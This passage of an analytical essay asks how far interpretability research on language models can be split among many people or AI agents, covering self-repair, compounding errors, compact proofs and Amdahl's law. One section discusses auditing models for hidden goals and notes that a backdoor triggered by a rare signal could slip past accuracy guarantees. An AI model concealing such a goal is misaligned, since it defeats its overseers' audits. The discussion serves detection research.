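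An organiser can estimate how many of the agents' explanations are true by mixing in others already known to be true or false. If the test accepts 80% of the known true ones and 5% of the known false ones, and accepts 125 of the agents' 1,000, then about 100 of the 1,000 must be true. The known false explanations have to be as convincing as the mistakes that agents really make. Labels swapped at random between neurons would be much easier to reject, and would make the test look better than it is.

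## The parts that resist division, and the limit they set on speed

Even if every worker correctly explained their own part, the project could still fail to explain the model. Some facts about a model concern several parts at once, and some research has to happen before anyone can assign the parts.

### Parts that compensate for each other

Removing a component is the most direct way to find out what it does, but self-repair makes the result hard to interpret. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers one at a time from a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. Removing layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more to the right answer. When they removed a middle layer, later parts of the model together compensated for about 70% of what the answer had lost.

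"Interpretability in the Wild", which described the Mary and John circuit, suggested that backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But Google DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so its backup heads must have another cause.

To see why this is a problem for separate workers, suppose that head A adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and that head B adds 3 only if A hasn't:

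| Heads removed | Contribution to the right answer |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| A | 3 |
| B | 3 |
| A and B | 0 |

The worker who studies A finds that removing it changes nothing, and so does the worker who studies B. They would both report a useless head, although neither made a mistake in the experiment. If $E$ is the drop in the score, the interaction between the heads is

$$I(A,B) = E(A,B) - E(A) - E(B) = 3 - 0 - 0 = 3$$

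Measuring it requires removing both heads together. The backup name movers in the Mary and John circuit behave much like B.

GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads form 719,400 pairs and 287,280,400 triples. The pairs outnumber the 705,000 possible connections between heads because they include heads in the same layer, which can't feed each other but can do the same job. At one second per test, one machine would take a little over eight days to test the pairs and about nine years to test the triples. The tests don't depend on each other, so a thousand machines could finish the triples in less than four days. But this covers only one behaviour, and testing every possible group of heads is infeasible because the number of groups has more than 360 digits.

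A researcher can find many of the backups in fewer runs by removing each head once and recording which later components change their contributions, as McGrath and colleagues did with layers. For 1,200 heads, this takes 1,200 runs. It would miss two heads that send the same information to a later component that needs only one copy, because neither head changes when the other is removed.

Self-repair also occurs when researchers remove single heads. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found it in several families of models on ordinary text. In the paper's example, a head contributes 0.5 to the score of the correct word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2 because the rest of the model makes up the other 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

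Part of the repair comes from rescaling rather than from another head. Before the final matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and all the remaining contributions grow. By a rough estimate, this makes up for around 30% of a head's contribution in many layers, and a worker looking for a backup head to explain that share wouldn't find one.

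Neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output also reduce the measured effect of removing that head. If a head adds 1 to a word's score and later neurons respond by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the score falls by only 0.3. For one head that Rushing and Nanda studied, no neuron was among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of the tokens examined. An organiser therefore can't rely on a permanent list of which neurons compensate for which head.

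Their best reply to the problem is that finding a circuit only requires sorting components into important and unimportant ones. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so a head can lose much of its apparent effect and still stand out. This reply seems good enough for finding the main parts of a circuit, but it is less helpful for borderline components or when the repair is complete. They also have the impression, based on evidence they call anecdotal, that previous token heads and induction heads aren't repaired.

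Rushing and Nanda caution that some self-repair may be a side effect of the unnatural state in which ablation leaves a model. But layers also counteract each other in unaltered models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of the seven model families they studied, many layers partly reversed what the layer just before them had written to the residual stream. The contributions of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2 on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction).

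When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, so the next layer was responding to the earlier one. It cancelled some directions almost completely and strengthened others by about half.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several possible features and the next removes the wrong ones, though they haven't tested this directly. At the end of the number 1,808,202, for example, a layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". A worker who studied only the first layer could describe all three features correctly without knowing that the next layer removes two of them.

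Giving neighbouring layers to the same worker would help, but any division of the layers separates some neighbours, so the assignments would have to overlap. Patrawala and colleagues didn't find the effect in GPT-2, the source of many of the best-known circuits, so experience with GPT-2 may make other models look easier to divide than they are.

### Small errors in a combined explanation

An explanation simplifies what a component does, which usually leaves a small error. A hundred errors of size 1 add up to 100 if they all push the answer in the same direction, but typically to about 10 if their directions are random, because they mostly cancel. A worker who knows only the error in one explanation can't tell whether the errors will add up or cancel.

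*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied the problem in a model small enough for exact calculations. The model has one attention head and no MLP layers, and it outputs the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The head attends about 3.4 times as much to each number as to the number one below it, then copies what it attends to.

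They turned this explanation into *compact proofs*, which are calculations that guarantee a minimum accuracy without running the model on every input. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume the worst. These are some of the average results for 151 models that they trained on the task:

| Type of proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
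| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
| Treat the paths through the model separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Use the full explanation, with a cruder limit on some errors | Under 0.001% | 2 million |

The models' real accuracy is the same in every row, but the accuracy that the proof guarantees changes. Using more of the explanation makes the proof much shorter, but the parts left out of the explanation then weaken the guarantee more.

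One of Gross and colleagues' failed attempts is especially relevant to dividing the work. The head's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together, and a simple pattern approximates the product very well. They also tried simplifying each matrix separately. Each simplification had only a small error, but they couldn't explain how the errors would combine, so the proof had to allow for the worst combination. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, too large for the proof to guarantee anything useful.

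An organiser who gave each matrix to a different worker would have the same problem. Even if every worker correctly reported a small error, the combined explanation would have no guarantee. Someone would still have to multiply the matrices together to rule out the worst case.

Redwood had a similar but milder problem with the bracket model. The combined explanation recovered 72% of the model's performance, close to the 74% obtained by multiplying the two partial explanations' scores. If scores always multiplied this way, ten explanations that each recovered 86% would together recover only 22%.

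Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might settle for estimates of the typical case instead of guarantees about the worst case. This seems reasonable, since the actual errors in their model did little harm. But they suspect there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up. In that case, a computer could check that the combined explanation works, but people might not understand why it does.

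An organiser should therefore test explanations in combination as they arrive. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess causal explanations found by any method, so an organiser could in principle use them to score the combined account. But Gross and colleagues tried compact proofs only on one-layer models without MLPs, and it isn't clear that they would give useful guarantees for a large language model.

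### Claims about the whole model

Some of the most important questions about a model concern the model as a whole, such as whether it has a hidden goal. One worker might settle that question by finding such a goal, but the model may still have one even if every worker finds nothing.

Suppose an organiser divides the 1,638,400 neurons of Qwen3-32B among workers and asks them to flag any that look suspicious. If one in a thousand harmless neurons looks suspicious, the workers will flag about 1,640 of them, and someone will have to examine each one. A goal that depends on a combination of ordinary neurons, like Nanda's pointed objects and socks, might not produce any flags.

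Workers may find real clues without recognising what they mean. In Anthropic's auditing game, many workers could look for the model's odd behaviours separately, but someone had to notice what those behaviours had in common.

A compact proof does establish something about a whole model, since it covers every possible input. Gross and colleagues say their approach can apply to any aspect of performance that can be formally specified, but it isn't clear how anyone would formally specify a hidden goal. A guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% also allows mistakes on about 787,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, so a model that misbehaves only in response to a rare signal could still meet the guarantee.

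The best reply is to make a weaker claim, such as "We found no sign of a hidden goal in these situations with these tools." Many workers can establish this together by dividing up the situations. The organiser can also test the same workers on models with planted goals. Suppose they find 90% of the planted goals and never report one that isn't there. If a new model was thought to have a 10% chance of a hidden goal, finding nothing should lower that to about 1%. This is useful evidence, although the true figure would probably be higher because real goals may be harder to find than planted ones.

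### How separable the parts are

These problems would be much smaller if language models consisted of fairly separate groups of parts. The economist Herbert Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* when the parts within each group affect each other much more than they affect parts of other groups. One of his examples was a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions within them. Temperatures even out much faster within a room than between rooms, so someone studying one room can use only the average temperature of each other room.

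If language models are like this, a worker needs only a short summary of what happens outside the assigned group. Some evidence suggests they are. When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer, typically only a few later layers changed. Apart from the one that compensated, the remaining attention layers contributed almost exactly what they had before. Patrawala and colleagues likewise found systematic opposition between neighbouring layers but not between distant ones. In a model with 32 layers, only 31 of the 496 pairs of layers are neighbours.

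A layer shouldn't be treated as self-contained, though, because its neurons may serve many unrelated behaviours. McGrath and colleagues also studied only factual recall, and measured only what each layer contributed directly to the answer. They note that later layers might still be using information that the compensating layer had replaced. So their results don't resolve Shlegeris and Greenblatt's doubt about whether a transformer's activity forms clusters that someone could study separately.

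A different reason for optimism is that Cammarata expects each explained neuron to constrain the explanations of connected ones. If he is right, combining the explanations would help to correct them, because a wrong description would often conflict with the descriptions of neighbouring neurons. But later work would then also depend on earlier work.

Suppose agents must finish each of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers before starting the next, and each neuron takes ten minutes. One agent would need about 31 years for the whole model. With one agent for each of the 25,600 neurons in a layer, the job would take just under 11 hours, and adding more agents wouldn't make it faster. Ten complete rounds of revision would take only about four and a half days.

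The dependence is therefore a minor obstacle if agents can explain the layers. If people had to do it and each layer took a month, explaining the whole model would take more than five years, no matter how many people joined.

### Inventing methods and choosing questions

Before anyone can assign neurons or layers to researchers, someone has to work out what a good explanation is and how to find one. Soares (2022), in *A note about differential technological development*, distinguishes *parallel* research, which many people can do at the same time, from *serial* research, in which each step depends on the one before. He thinks observing the behaviour of current systems is mostly parallel, while developing new theories is mostly serial. He gives Einstein's general relativity as an example of serial work, and thinks it would have been hard to reach without years of concentrated effort by one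 researcher.

Soares illustrates the distinction with a simplified calculation. Suppose that learning to make advanced AI safe takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of these in separate five-year pieces. The other 100 are four pieces that take 25 years each. Forty people could finish in 25 years, with four of them on the long pieces and 36 on the rest. Four thousand people would also need 25 years.

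He ranks studying an AI's mind among the most parallel kinds of work, if researchers already have good enough tools for looking inside it. A commenter on the post objects that parts of interpretability are serial too, such as first working out how to interpret transformers. Another reply says that once someone has invented the basic framework, an enormous number of engineers could work in parallel.

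These views are compatible, and the field's move from neurons to SAE features, and for some researchers back to neurons, supports them. A thousand extra workers in 2023 could have labelled many more neurons, but they probably couldn't have replaced the years of experience with SAEs, because people learned about many of SAEs' problems only by using them.

Choosing what to work on is also hard to divide. It takes what researchers call *research taste*, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing and when to give up on an approach. People learn much of it by working with someone who already has it, which is one reason the lack of mentorship at REMIX was a serious complaint. Suppose that ten experienced researchers can each guide five newcomers, and that newcomers need three years before they can guide others. The field can then train 50 people now and 300 in three years, but it can't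 train 300 now, even if it has the money.

Copying a trained model takes hardly any time, so AI agents might avoid this problem if they can do research that requires this kind of judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can already do so. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and can be controlled. The other was about how to detect when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike its training data.

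An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the language model and separate funds for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, fixed faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

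Many of the agents' first ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents abandoned their more ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent. A reviewing agent rejected the drafts in all fifteen rounds and noticed many of the faults the authors later criticised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to change the research.

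The study is small, and its reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. However, when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the model failed in nearly all the same ways. They plan to test newer models, which may do better. For now, the results suggest that an organiser can delegate running experiments much more safely than choosing them.

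Running more copies of an agent helps less if they all make the same mistakes. If each copy tests the most ambitious idea first and drops it too soon, a hundred copies may drop the same good idea. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, argues that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Trammell expects that developers could eventually make groups of agents more varied than groups of people. Until then, an organiser could require a second agent to repeat a test with more data before anyone abandons an important idea.

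### How much faster a larger group can be

Computer scientists use *Amdahl's law* to calculate how much faster a job becomes when only part of it can be split. Let $p$ be the share that can be split and $N$ the number of workers. If one worker would take a time of 1, then $N$ workers take $1-p$ for the part that can't be split and $p/N$ for the rest. The speed-up is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p)+p/N}$$

Suppose a project would take one worker 10,000 hours, of which 1,000 can't be split. Then $p$, the fraction of the work that can be split, is 0.9. Ten workers would finish in 1,900 hours, which is 5.3 times as fast as one. A hundred would finish in 1,090 hours, or 9.2 times as fast. No number of workers could finish in less than 1,000 hours, so the speed-up can never exceed 10.

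The limit depends heavily on $p$:

| Share that can be split | 10 workers | 100 workers | 1,000 workers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

Labelling neurons with an existing method probably belongs near the bottom of this table, while inventing a better way to explain circuits could easily belong near the top.

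The formula also assumes that workers can cooperate at no cost. Suppose instead that each additional worker adds a fixed amount of time to the project, because everyone has to read that worker's results. If this takes a fraction $c$ of the time one worker would need for the whole project, the speed-up becomes

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p)+p/N+cN}$$

More workers reduce $p/N$ but increase $cN$. The best number of workers is $N = \sqrt{p/c}$, where the two terms are equal. If each worker adds one hour to the 10,000-hour project, $c$ is 0.0001 and the best number is about 95. The project then takes 1,000 hours for the part that can't be split, about 95 for the divided work and another 95 for reading, so it finishes 8.4 times as fast as it would with one worker.

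A thousand workers would finish the divided work in nine hours but spend 1,000 hours reading each other's results. Including the work that can't be divided, they would take 2,009 hours, longer than the 1,910 hours ten workers would take. This is a strong reason to have people or agents summarise results for each other, so that not everyone has to read everything.

Some work, such as checking agents' experiments, has to wait for a particular person but isn't serial in Soares's sense. If each check takes half an hour, one person can check only two results an hour, however many agents there are. Hiring a second checker would double that limit, whereas a second theorist might not shorten the work on a theoretical problem at all.

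The organiser can also use a larger group to do a larger job. Suppose developing a method takes 1,000 hours and using it to explain a behaviour takes 100. With 90 behaviours, $p$ is 0.9 and the limit is 10. With 900, $p$ rises to almost 0.99 and the limit to 91, because the method still takes only 1,000 hours to develop. Large groups are therefore most useful after someone has found a method that works on many behaviours. If the method fails halfway through and someone has to develop another, much of the advantage disappears.

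Better tools can also change $p$ and $c$. Trammell uses the term *parallelization technology* for tools and methods that let more researchers work usefully at once, such as software that coordinates teams of agents. Agents have a considerable advantage over people here because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records without years of training. He expects this to bring a large one-time improvement but not remove the limit. Some experiments also consist of steps that must happen in order, which faster chips can shorten but more computers can't.

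The values of $p$ and $c$ used here are assumptions. Trammell says the effect of these limits on AI research has barely been studied. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem and measuring how much progress they make in a fixed period.

For interpretability, the problem could be to explain a set of circuits with known answers. If ten agents finished five times as fast as one, and coordination took almost no time, rearranging Amdahl's law would give

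$$p = \frac{1-1/S}{1-1/N} = \frac{0.8}{0.9} \approx 0.89$$

A hundred agents should then be about 8.3 times as fast as one. If they were only seven times as fast, a coordination overhead of roughly 0.0002 per agent could account for the difference. Even a careful measurement of this kind would probably overestimate $p$ for a whole interpretability project, because circuits with known answers don't require anyone to invent a new method.
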